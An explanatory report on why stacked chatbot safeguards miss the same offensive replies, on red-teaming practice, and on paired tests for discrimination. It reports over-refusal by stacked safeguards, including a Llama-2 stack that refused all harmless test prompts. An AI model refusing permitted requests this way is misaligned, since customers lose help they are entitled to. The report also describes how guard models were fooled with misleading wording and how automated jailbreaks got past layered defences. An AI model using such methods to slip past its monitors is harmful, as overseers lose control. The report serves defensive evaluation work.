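Guard models learn from labelled examples, so a flaw in those examples can cause several guards to miss the same messages. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in two widely used training datasets. In both, a certain kind of innocuous wording appeared almost exclusively in replies labelled harmless, so guards could learn to treat it as a sign of safety. The team added this wording to harmful replies and left the harmful part unchanged. WildGuard, trained on one of the datasets, then missed a further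 38% of the harmful replies. The larger version of GuardReasoner, trained on the other, missed a further 16%. Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe replies missed only about 5% more, barely above the increase when the team added neutral sentences instead.

Feng and colleagues did not count how often two guards missed the same reply, but a deployer who combined WildGuard with GuardReasoner would risk such shared misses. They are also hard to rule out in advance for other combinations. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have the same weakness to varying degrees, and their developers have not described the training data.

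Shared base models are another cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. On another leaderboard, which listed base architectures, models with the same one also agreed more often. Models sold by different companies may still be the same underneath. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

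More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which is different from ρ. Two harm classifiers that both miss an offensive reply always make the same mistake, because there is only one way to miss it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did measure the correlation. Nine LLMs from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

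n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different companies. The correlation barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt for every judge or made their answers more random, and it rose when they reasoned step by step. Judging sentences differs from detecting insults, but the tasks are similar enough to make the value of a panel of general LLMs doubtful.

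In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four LLM classifiers on 3,728 sentences for hate speech. Each classifier had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but all four were wrong on the same 26 sentences. Independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such cases, even allowing for some kinds of sentence being harder than others. The shared errors were concentrated in abuse of individuals, where the models applied a broader definition of hate than the benchmark did. These errors were false alarms, but if the models' definition were narrower than the deployer's, they would miss the same messages.

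A gap in the written policy can also make stacked checks miss the same messages. If the policy mistakenly omits a rule against swearing, every check that applies it correctly will let the chatbot swear, whichever models the deployer uses. Testing won't reveal the gap if the people who label the test messages follow the same policy, because they won't mark the swearing as a violation.

Finally, some messages are hard for any reader to classify. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. All five flagged too little implied hate and too many reclaimed slurs and messages that argue against hate. A second service bought to catch veiled insults may therefore miss the same ones as the first.

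### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Two checks can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of offensive replies are plain insults and 20% are veiled ones. Two unrelated checks each miss 2% of the plain insults and 42% of the veiled ones, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 0.04% of the plain insults and 17.6% of the veiled ones, or 3.6% of all offensive replies. That is more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all offensive replies, and corresponds to a ρ of 0.28.

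The guards' misses overlap here entirely because the same replies are hard for both to classify. With the flawed training data, both guards can miss even an obviously harmful reply because they have learned to treat the same misleading wording as a sign that it is safe.

How to reduce the overlap depends on its cause. If two guards miss the same messages because they share a flaw, replacing one with a guard trained on different data should remove much of the overlap. If the missed messages are veiled insults that are hard for any guard to detect, a replacement will help only if it is better at recognising them, perhaps because it can read the whole conversation or because people who know the local insults supplied its examples.

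### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate these causes in a stack of LLM safeguards. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak training to refuse, in seven ways:

- a guard model that checks requests and replies
- two detectors that read the answering model's internal state, one at an early layer of its network and one in the middle
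- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a program that has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a request and goes by the majority

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used an automated attack, which adapted its prompts to each safeguard, to try to make the model produce 100 kinds of harmful content. They repeated the attack three times with different random choices. They point out that two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses, which require different tests.

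| Sense of failing together | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Same goal: an attacker can obtain the same harmful content despite either safeguard | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it |
| Same prompt: one prompt gets past both safeguards | Give both safeguards identical prompts |
| Whole stack: an attacker gets past all the safeguards at once | Attack the assembled system |

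The formula for joint misses applies only when the safeguards are tested on the same prompts. A safeguard that misses one prompt may still stop a different prompt that gets past the other safeguard, even if an attacker can eventually achieve the same goal against both.

In the same-goal test, correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, and any two of those runs succeeded on largely the same goals, with an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. No pair of safeguards could be distinguished from two runs of the same attack, so these correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

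This does not make the safeguards independent. Much of the overlap arises because the model produces some kinds of harmful content more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model produced each kind, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses more readily, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%.

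Difficulty explained much less in Kohli's study, just 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about an item, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it on the answering model. An item can be easy for people and hard for every LLM, so the two results are compatible. They also show that any estimate of "shared difficulty" depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

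In the same-prompt test, two of the safeguards missed exactly the same attack prompts, but only because neither blocked any of the 800. Two others blocked at most 30, while the guard model blocked 786. A deployer should therefore check that each layer catches something before considering whether the layers miss the same messages.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together, and 2.3% of attempts succeeded. The guard model alone let through 3.0%, too close to show any benefit from the other six. Without the guard model, the remaining six together let through 57%, while the best of them alone let through 65%. If attacks had succeeded only on goals where all six had failed when tested separately, the rate would have been 47%. Stacking the six therefore lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points compared with the best one alone, instead of the expected 17.

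False refusals were also worse than predicted. The researchers gave each safeguard 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of these prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The model without safeguards refused 8.

The safeguards' effects did not simply add up because some of them do more than block. One changes the model's instructions and another alters the prompt, so the layers affect each other's results. A customer-service system that rewrites messages between checks could have the same problem. It should refuse harmless messages much less often, though, because few questions about parcels resemble requests for harmful content.

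The guard model's success also depended on the attack. Against the automated search, it cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful content, from 0.74 to 0.03. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested an attack in which an LLM revised its own requests after reading the replies. The guard cut this attack's success rate only from 0.22 to 0.19, even though the attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts.

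These rates are not reliable estimates for current services. Both target models are small and old, and the researchers chose Vicuna as their main target because they could measure overlap only between safeguards that sometimes fail. On Llama-2, none of 300 attempts got past the full stack, but it refused all 100 harmless prompts. The tests also used single requests for harmful content, not long conversations with angry customers. A deployer that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal state.

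There is still reason to test the assembled system with newer models, because layers in any stack can interact and miss the same messages. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that three more recent models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, answered 366, 411 and 568 harmful requests respectively that both a monitor of the model's internal state and Llama Guard 3 had let through. The monitor, Llama Guard 3 and the model's own refusals can therefore all fail on the same request, but these counts don't show whether they do so more often than chance would predict.

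### What to vary between layers

Dung and Mai argue that a safeguard is more useful if it fails under different conditions from the others. They compared seven techniques for preventing advanced AI from causing harm with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three techniques that take few resources to apply, including training on human feedback and training on feedback from another AI, can fail under the same five conditions because they build on the same standard training process. The analysis is theoretical and concerns catastrophic harm, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose refusal training and output guardrail both come from one developer's training process.

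They also suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of existing ones. The joint-miss formula shows when this works for a chatbot. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of offensive replies. Adding a backup that also misses 10%, with a ρ of 0.5 between the two checks, gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%. An independent backup that misses 30% gives a joint rate of 3%, and any independent backup that misses less than 55% would be better than the correlated one.

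Choosing guards from different model families may not be enough to keep them from missing the same messages. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. How often both models err depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation, so a deployer should not choose a much weaker guard just because another company makes it.

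Changing how the check works looks more promising. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that when checking the actions of AI agents, a layer of fixed rules and an LLM judge overlapped far less in their misses than two LLM judges did. For a chatbot, a word list for slurs and swearing pairs well with a guard model, because the list flags a forbidden word whatever the rest of the message says, and the guard model can catch insults that contain no forbidden word.

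The checks can also differ in what they read. One can judge the reply together with the customer's message, and the other can judge the reply alone, which makes the second check harder for the customer to manipulate. To find gaps in the policy, the deployer can ask people who did not write it to label a sample of replies by their own judgement, then review the replies they labelled offensive but the policy allows.

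A deployer can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same offensive replies and counting those that both miss. People have to label these replies independently of the checks, because when both checks miss a reply, staff have no flag or disagreement to investigate. Agreement between checks is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

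Correlated checks can still be useful, because any check that catches offensive replies the others miss reduces the number that reach customers. Correlation only makes the reduction smaller. With a ρ of 0.5, a second check reduces the misses in the earlier example from 100 to 55 per 1,000 offensive replies.

Whether the reduction justifies a second check depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, of which 100 are offensive, and its existing check misses 10 of those. A second check with the same miss rate and a ρ of 0.5 stops 4.5 more on average. If it also flags another 1% of the harmless replies, it blocks about 10,000 of them, or more than 2,000 for each extra offensive reply it stops. If the two checks' misses were independent, it would still block about 1,100 harmless replies for each extra offensive one. For a delivery firm, a short list of slurs may therefore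 be a better second layer than another guard model, because it would almost never block an answer about a parcel, though it would catch fewer offensive replies.

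## Red-teaming before release

Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the chatbot on purpose, is a way to learn before release what a determined customer can get it to say. DPD learned this about its own chatbot after release, from a customer's screenshots. Measuring how many labelled messages each check misses may not show what the finished chatbot can be made to say.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, studied how companies red-team by interviewing experts, talking to firms and joining real exercises. Its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) divides the work into four steps: form a team and set its objectives, write and run the attacks, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. For example, a clothes retailer could follow these steps before launching a chatbot that uses product pages and customer reviews to answer questions about orders, sizes and returns.

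### Objectives and testers

The retailer starts from its written policy, which forbids swearing, insults, hate and demeaning stereotypes. Ofcom advises firms to decide in advance what result would make a system unsafe, and to keep the option of cancelling the release. A team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the chatbot already meets.

The retailer also gives testers a few days to look for anything that might upset a customer, so that it can find gaps in the policy.

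Some of the testing should imitate ordinary use, because most of the retailer's customers will never attack the chatbot. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had experts from nine Asian countries test LLMs for cultural bias in their own languages. Biased output was "not uncommon in everyday use", according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

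The retailer's customer-service staff know how people write when a parcel is late, so they are good at finding failures in ordinary conversations. *Red Teaming xGen Text Generation Model for Safety* describes how more than 100 employees at the software company Salesforce spent several weeks writing thousands of prompts about harms specific to its business. But employees tend to share the company's assumptions, including any that shaped the policy.

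Outside specialists bring knowledge of coded language and attack methods. Ofcom says the safety firm ActiveFence had experts on subjects such as hate speech write over 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Their Bengali prompts used the phrases of Bangladeshi nationalists hostile to Hindus, which a translator working from English would be unlikely to produce. Knowledge of AI seems to matter less. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each flaw they found. A member of its safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI but got past its filters through creativity and persistence.

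People from the groups that a chatbot might demean can recognise insinuations that others would overlook. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes a test of an assistant for employees of a Thai bank's technology arm. The assistant handled well-known sensitivities well, such as insults to the monarchy, but it was biased against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok. The security firm Vulcan found this bias with test cases designed specifically to detect it, and someone must know about a prejudice to write such cases.

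Automated attackers are programs that write prompts, read the replies and try again. Their main advantage is volume. Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid workers, while a program from the testing firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 to Changi Airport's chatbot in a pilot lasting a few months. However, these programs rely on an automated grader to identify offensive replies, so they can't learn to provoke insults that the grader misses.

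*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), written by Microsoft's own testers, reports that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. It recommends automation for covering more ground, but says that people are still needed for their expertise, cultural knowledge and sense of how a reply would affect someone in distress. It also distinguishes red-teaming, which looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet, from benchmarking, which puts the same questions to every system so that scores are comparable.

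### Running the attacks

The retailer uses all four kinds of testers, with these invented results:

| Category | Testers | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing and insults | Customer-service staff | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Hate and slurs | Outside specialists | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Demeaning stereotypes | People from affected groups | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Swearing, insults and hate | Automated attacker | 5,100 | 31 | 0.6% |
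| Total | | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |

The overall rate of 1% mostly reflects the automated attacker, which made 85% of the attempts. The retailer could lower this rate without fixing anything, just by running the program for longer. The 7% rate for stereotypes should worry the retailer more, because those testers asked ordinary questions about clothes.

Each prompt needs several runs because the same prompt can get different replies. If a prompt produces an insult one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs reduce that to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Vulcan repeated identical attacks on the Thai assistant in separate sessions for this reason. Its 1,276 test cases combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters.

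Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, although the sample was limited. Attacks in Thai written with Latin letters succeeded less often, but only because the assistant did not fully understand them. A better model might understand the same messages and give offensive answers, so testers should record failures to understand separately from refusals.

Ofcom estimates the cost of an exercise on a similar scale, in which an invented social media company sends 10,000 prompts to its chatbot to test for content about eating disorders. Twelve people spend a total of 143 working days on it, with 55 spent running the attacks and 88 on planning, analysis and reporting. The estimate leaves out computing costs and the cost of any fixes. A smaller company can do less. Many of the projects in a Singaporean pilot took 50 to 100 hours, and most testers used a few hundred test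 cases.

### Why graders disagree

Graders can pass or fail each reply, or rate how bad it is. For Changi Airport's chatbot, PRISM Eval used an LLM as the grader, with a scale from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) reports that only scores of 3 or more counted as successful attacks. This scoring suits requests for dangerous instructions, where detail makes an answer worse, but it works less well for insults, because a one-word slur gives no information and would still embarrass an airport.

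The retailer could instead use three grades: acceptable, rude or clumsy, and clearly offensive. IMDA recommends keeping the scale simple, because people apply complicated ones inconsistently.

Even with a simple scale, graders will disagree. Suppose a customer asks whether a dress comes in a larger size, and the chatbot says yes but adds that a darker colour would be "more flattering on you". One grader reads this as ordinary fashion advice and another as a remark about the customer's weight. Both readings are plausible, and the policy has no rule on whether the chatbot may comment on a customer's body.

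Culture and law make red-teaming harder. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) reports that testers of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot met a "grey zone" between acceptable and unacceptable answers about race and religion. They also found it hard to tell a proper refusal from an unhelpful one. Fatigue is another problem, as one person told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content.

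The share of replies on which graders agree can hide serious disagreement. Suppose two graders each judge the same 200 replies, and each flags 20, but only 12 of these are the same. They agree on those 12 and on the 172 that neither flagged, which is 92% of the total. But two people who each flagged 10% of replies at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a standard measure that corrects for this:

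κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The graders disagreed on 16 of the 28 replies that at least one of them flagged. The person responsible for the policy should decide these cases and add the decisions to the policy as examples.

An LLM can grade far more replies than people can, but people need to check its grades. At Changi, a second testing firm, Guardrails AI, spent three to four rounds adjusting its automated graders to match the airport's criteria. If the retailer's grader wrongly failed 1% of acceptable replies, it would produce about 50 false failures across the program's 5,100 attempts, more than the 31 real ones. People therefore have to read every reply the grader flags.

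Reviewers should also read a sample of the replies that the grader passes. In the Malaysian test, experts reviewed only high-risk replies with low safety scores, so they would not have seen an insult that the grader scored as safe. Such mistakes can be common. In research that Ofcom cites, one popular hate speech detector misclassified 87% of the hate speech in a test set.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

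Teams often summarise the results as an attack success rate. Ofcom counts the share of prompts that succeed, but other testers count the share of goals that an attacker achieves. Suppose testers use a program to make 100 attempts at each of ten goals, such as getting the chatbot to insult a particular group, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per goal is 10% if all ten successes concern the same goal, or 100% if each goal has one success.

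The number of tries also determines what a rate means in practice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting an offensive reply, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that attempts are independent, whereas in practice some prompts nearly always fail and attackers learn from the replies they get. A prankster needs only one success to post a screenshot, so a deployer that publishes a success rate should state how many tries the attacker had.

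A small test also gives an imprecise estimate. One success in ten attempts and 100 in 1,000 are both rates of 10%, but if the attempts are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45% for the small test and from about 8% to 12% for the large one. Even if no attempt succeeds, the real success rate may be above zero.

Testers also need a baseline for the attack success rate. The firm AIDX tested the Malaysian chatbot with 680 attacks, applying ten attack methods to each of 68 prompts supplied by the chatbot's maker. It found the success rate hard to interpret by itself, so it ran the same tests on the underlying model without the application's safeguards. The published chart is an illustration that disguises the actual results, so other deployers can copy the comparison but can't tell how much the safeguards helped.

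PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps its program needed to get an unwanted reply. This is closer to what a deployer wants to know, which is how persistent a customer would have to be to get one. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so Changi Airport had to judge the result by its own expectations.

### The model and the whole application

A model that behaves well by itself may not behave well once it is given a retailer's instructions and customer reviews, so testers need to attack the whole application. Their tests can also show that the application needs another layer, as when the Government Digital Service (GDS) added an output guardrail to GOV.UK Chat.

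IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines, recommends two kinds of tests. Output testing checks only the application's final replies. Component testing checks its parts, either one at a time or by removing one and seeing what changes.

Suppose the retailer's logs show that the model drafted 240 offensive replies in the 6,000 attempts and the output guardrail stopped 180 of them. The failure rate for the whole application is 1%, but the guardrail missed a quarter of the offensive drafts. If a new version of the model drafted twice as many offensive replies and the guardrail still missed a quarter, failures would double to 120, which the retailer could not have predicted from the final replies alone.

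Testers can also use the logs to find what needs repair. If some of the swearing came from a customer review that the chatbot quoted, the retailer should clean up its reviews rather than retrain the model. Vulcan tested another retailer's chatbot that avoids this problem by retrieving only from approved answers to common questions, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

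The Starter Kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. Each firm had to test an application that was live or about to go live, not just the underlying model. Only five of the applications served people outside the organisation. Testers red-teamed seven of the 17 and simulated unusual situations for ten.

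Finding suitable test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases. Testers used ready-made benchmarks in only five, partly because no public benchmark can test whether a chatbot answers correctly from a company's own documents. For a public health chatbot run by the Singaporean agency Synapxe, AIDX combined about 500 benchmark cases with 700 attack prompts adapted to healthcare.

The Changi Airport test shows how attacks and simulated conversations complement each other. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot in six categories, including hate and discrimination. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations per topic with realistic customers and checked for toxic language, invented facts and needless refusals. These simulations can reveal when a chatbot withstands attacks only because it refuses too much.

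Tools made for testing a model alone can miss weaknesses in a full application. PRISM Eval's program was intended mainly for LLMs, and AI Verify Foundation concludes that future tests of complete chatbots need more techniques suited to their filters and other components.

IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro on the airline's search assistant, which answers travel questions on its public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test with 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were entirely synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

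Resaro first tested the final answers. An LLM split each answer, and a reference answer known to be correct, into claims. A second step measured the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supported (precision) and the share of the reference's claims that the assistant included (recall). Resaro then tested whether the search found all the necessary documents, whether it fetched irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the answer. If the assistant wrongly tells a passenger she needs no visa, these component tests help show whether the search found the wrong page or the model misused the right one.

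The clothes retailer can trace an insult in the same way, but the airline's test did not check whether the assistant's safeguards against offensive replies work. The team had listed toxic output, biased output and attacks among the risks, but after considering the airline's existing safeguards, it tested only accuracy and completeness. That was a reasonable priority for an airline, since wrong travel advice can be costly. Resaro does not publish the assistant's scores.

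### From a finding to a fix

One of the retailer's testers writes that she uses a wheelchair and asks how to return a pair of trousers. The chatbot explains the procedure and adds, "Perhaps your carer could take care of this for you." She hasn't mentioned a carer. The reply is polite and contains no slur, and the output guardrail scores it 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5.

The retailer first changes its policy, which had banned demeaning stereotypes but left unclear whether these included assumptions about someone's abilities. Under the new rule, the chatbot must not suggest that a customer is less capable because of a disability, age or any other protected trait.

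Next, it writes new training examples for the guardrail. These cover other disabilities, traits and wordings. They also include harmless replies with similar words, such as an answer to a customer who asks whether her carer can collect a parcel.

After retraining, the retailer reconsiders the threshold, since the guardrail's scores will have changed. If similar replies now score around 0.4, the retailer can lower the threshold for this category to 0.35. IMDA suggests such a change when a classifier recognises unwanted content but scores it too low to block. The retailer should first test the new threshold on past replies to check that it doesn't cause too many false alarms.

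Finally, staff turn the tester's conversation into a regression test that they repeat after every change. Because the chatbot's wording varies, the test specifies what the reply must not imply, and staff run it several times.

Fixing only the exact prompts that failed would be quicker but dangerous. If the retailer banned the word "carer", all the prompts that had produced it would pass, but the chatbot could still write, "Maybe someone at home can help you." The ban would also block a useful answer to a customer whose carer is collecting a parcel. A guardrail that learned from a few similar examples might even treat the word "wheelchair" as a sign of harm and block harmless replies to disabled customers, so the fix would give them worse service.

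The retailer therefore needs new prompts, preferably from testers who have not seen the old ones. Suppose all 14 prompts that exposed stereotypes now pass, but four of 200 new ones fail. The fix has reduced the failure rate from 7% to about 2%, but retesting only the original prompts would have shown a rate of zero.

At Changi Airport, testers measured a baseline, the airport made improvements, and a follow-up test measured whether they had worked. Deployers can't assume that fixes work. Ofcom cites a 2023 study by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, in which chatbots from OpenAI and Google produced false narratives as readily as they had five months earlier, although both developers had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, and warn that the work is never complete.

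According to Ofcom, some firms are so eager to release a product that they skip fixing the problems red-teaming finds. One expert told the regulator that firms are also less likely to fix a failure that appears only after a long exchange, such as more than 20 messages, because ordinary users rarely go that far. This makes sense for offensive outputs that users trigger by accident, but less sense when people may deliberately provoke the chatbot to embarrass the firm in public.

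### When red-teaming becomes "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) criticises how loosely companies and researchers use the term "red-teaming". It compares industry exercises and research papers, and finds that they differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterwards. A company that says it has red-teamed its chatbot may have sent it 27,000 attacks, or asked two employees to type insults for an afternoon. The paper argues that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

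Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it is informative if the team fixes the scope beforehand, records its methods and publishes the results. Most of Ofcom's recommendations call for similar practices, including clear definitions of harm, success measures and thresholds set in advance, and wide sharing of results. Some developers fear that strict standards would lock in one approach while the field is still young. That is a reason not to prescribe how to test, but developers can still disclose what their testers did.

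The Singaporean pilot meets only part of this standard. Its organisers did not seek access to the test results. The published case studies describe methods in enough detail to help other deployers design tests, but they give almost no scores, so a traveller can't learn from them how often Changi Airport's chatbot says something hateful. The later report on the Thai assistant is more informative because it identifies the weaknesses that testers found, although it does not include how often they occurred.

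In May 2026, Singapore announced that the AI Verify Foundation would start accrediting testing firms by the third quarter, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation can help a retailer choose a competent tester, but customers cannot learn from it how the retailer's chatbot performed.

The criticism is therefore justified when a company offers the word "red-teaming" as proof of safety. But even an informal afternoon of testing is useful if the deployer finds and fixes an insulting reply. Outsiders can learn from the testing only if the deployer publishes the chatbot version, the categories tested, the kinds of testers, the number of attempts per goal, the grading rules and the failures. The retailer's table already contains much of this without revealing prompts that an attacker could copy.

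## Discrimination that checks on single messages cannot see

Red-teamers usually judge a chatbot one reply at a time. This is enough to find a slur, or an assumption that a wheelchair user has a carer, because the offence is in the reply itself. Unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the replies different people get.

Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days and lets its chatbot make exceptions after that. Two customers write on day 33, in identical words, that a sole has split. The chatbot tells Emily, "You're just past the deadline, but I've arranged a full refund." It tells Lakisha, "I'm sorry, but the 30-day return period has ended. Our care guide may help." Both replies are polite and within the policy, so an output guardrail would probably pass them, as would a person who read only one. The chatbot could also treat two customers named Emily differently if one wrote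 in African American English.

A chatbot with discretion can treat similar customers differently. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models as shop agents on requests that the shop's policy did not clearly settle. Agents with a "very helpful" persona denied significantly fewer requests than agents with a "direct" one. Words that suggest a customer's race might also affect such decisions, since a few words about the agent's manner did.

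### The paired test

The standard way to detect unequal treatment is a paired test, a method from labour economics. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 example in which two economists sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

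The shoe shop can test its chatbot in much the same way:

1. Write messages like those that customers send, including late refund requests.
2. Make two versions of each message that differ in one attribute, such as the customer's name or dialect.
3. Send each version several times, always in a new conversation.
4. Record the outcome of each conversation, such as a refund, a refusal or a wrong answer, without showing the graders which customer it was.
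5. Test whether the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain.

Changing only one attribute is hard because names that suggest race also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for the names it used. A difference in how a chatbot responds to Emily and Lakisha is therefore a response to everything the two names suggest.

When testers vary dialect, the two versions of a message should match in formality and swearing. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) recommends that speakers of the dialect write the messages. If that is impractical, it suggests a rule-based tool built on linguists' data, and it advises against LLMs because they exaggerate dialects. Testers can also combine cues. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent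 Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of software that grades call-centre staff, swaps only the name in one condition and adds linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish, in another.

The shop should test the complete system, because the refusal may come from a guardrail that flagged only one version of the message.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the chatbot refuses 4% of requests from one group of customers and 6% from another. If the two groups are independent, the number of conversations needed in each is:

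n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the refusal rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). For 4% and 6%, this comes to:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The shop therefore needs about 1,860 conversations per group, or 3,720 in all. It would need only about 280 per group to distinguish 4% from 10%, but about 6,740 to distinguish 4% from 5%.

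Matching the messages can reduce these numbers, because some requests are likely to fail whoever sends them. Suppose the chatbot refuses both versions of 3% of the messages, only the first version of 1%, and only the second version of 3%. The refusal rates are still 4% and 6%. McNemar's test, which uses the pairs with different outcomes, would need about 780 pairs, or 1,560 conversations.

The 780 messages should all be different, because hundreds of replies to one refund request would mostly show how the chatbot handles that request. If the shop samples several replies to each version, it should calculate the difference in refusal rates for each message, then test whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

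Comparing many groups can also mislead, because some group always comes last, even when the true error rates are equal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per group, the observed rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per group, the gap was still 4.6 points.

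Morla and colleagues made a similar mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. Chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25, because six scores usually span a wider range than two.

### Tests with names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. They generated replies to the same prompt for users with different names, and an LLM compared the replies without being shown which name went with each. It judged whether the difference would reinforce a harmful stereotype, for example if a request for project ideas got engineering projects under a man's name and education projects under a woman's.

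Such a pair can also arise by chance. If both names get each kind of reply half the time, a quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The team therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones, which gives a net rate of zero in this case.

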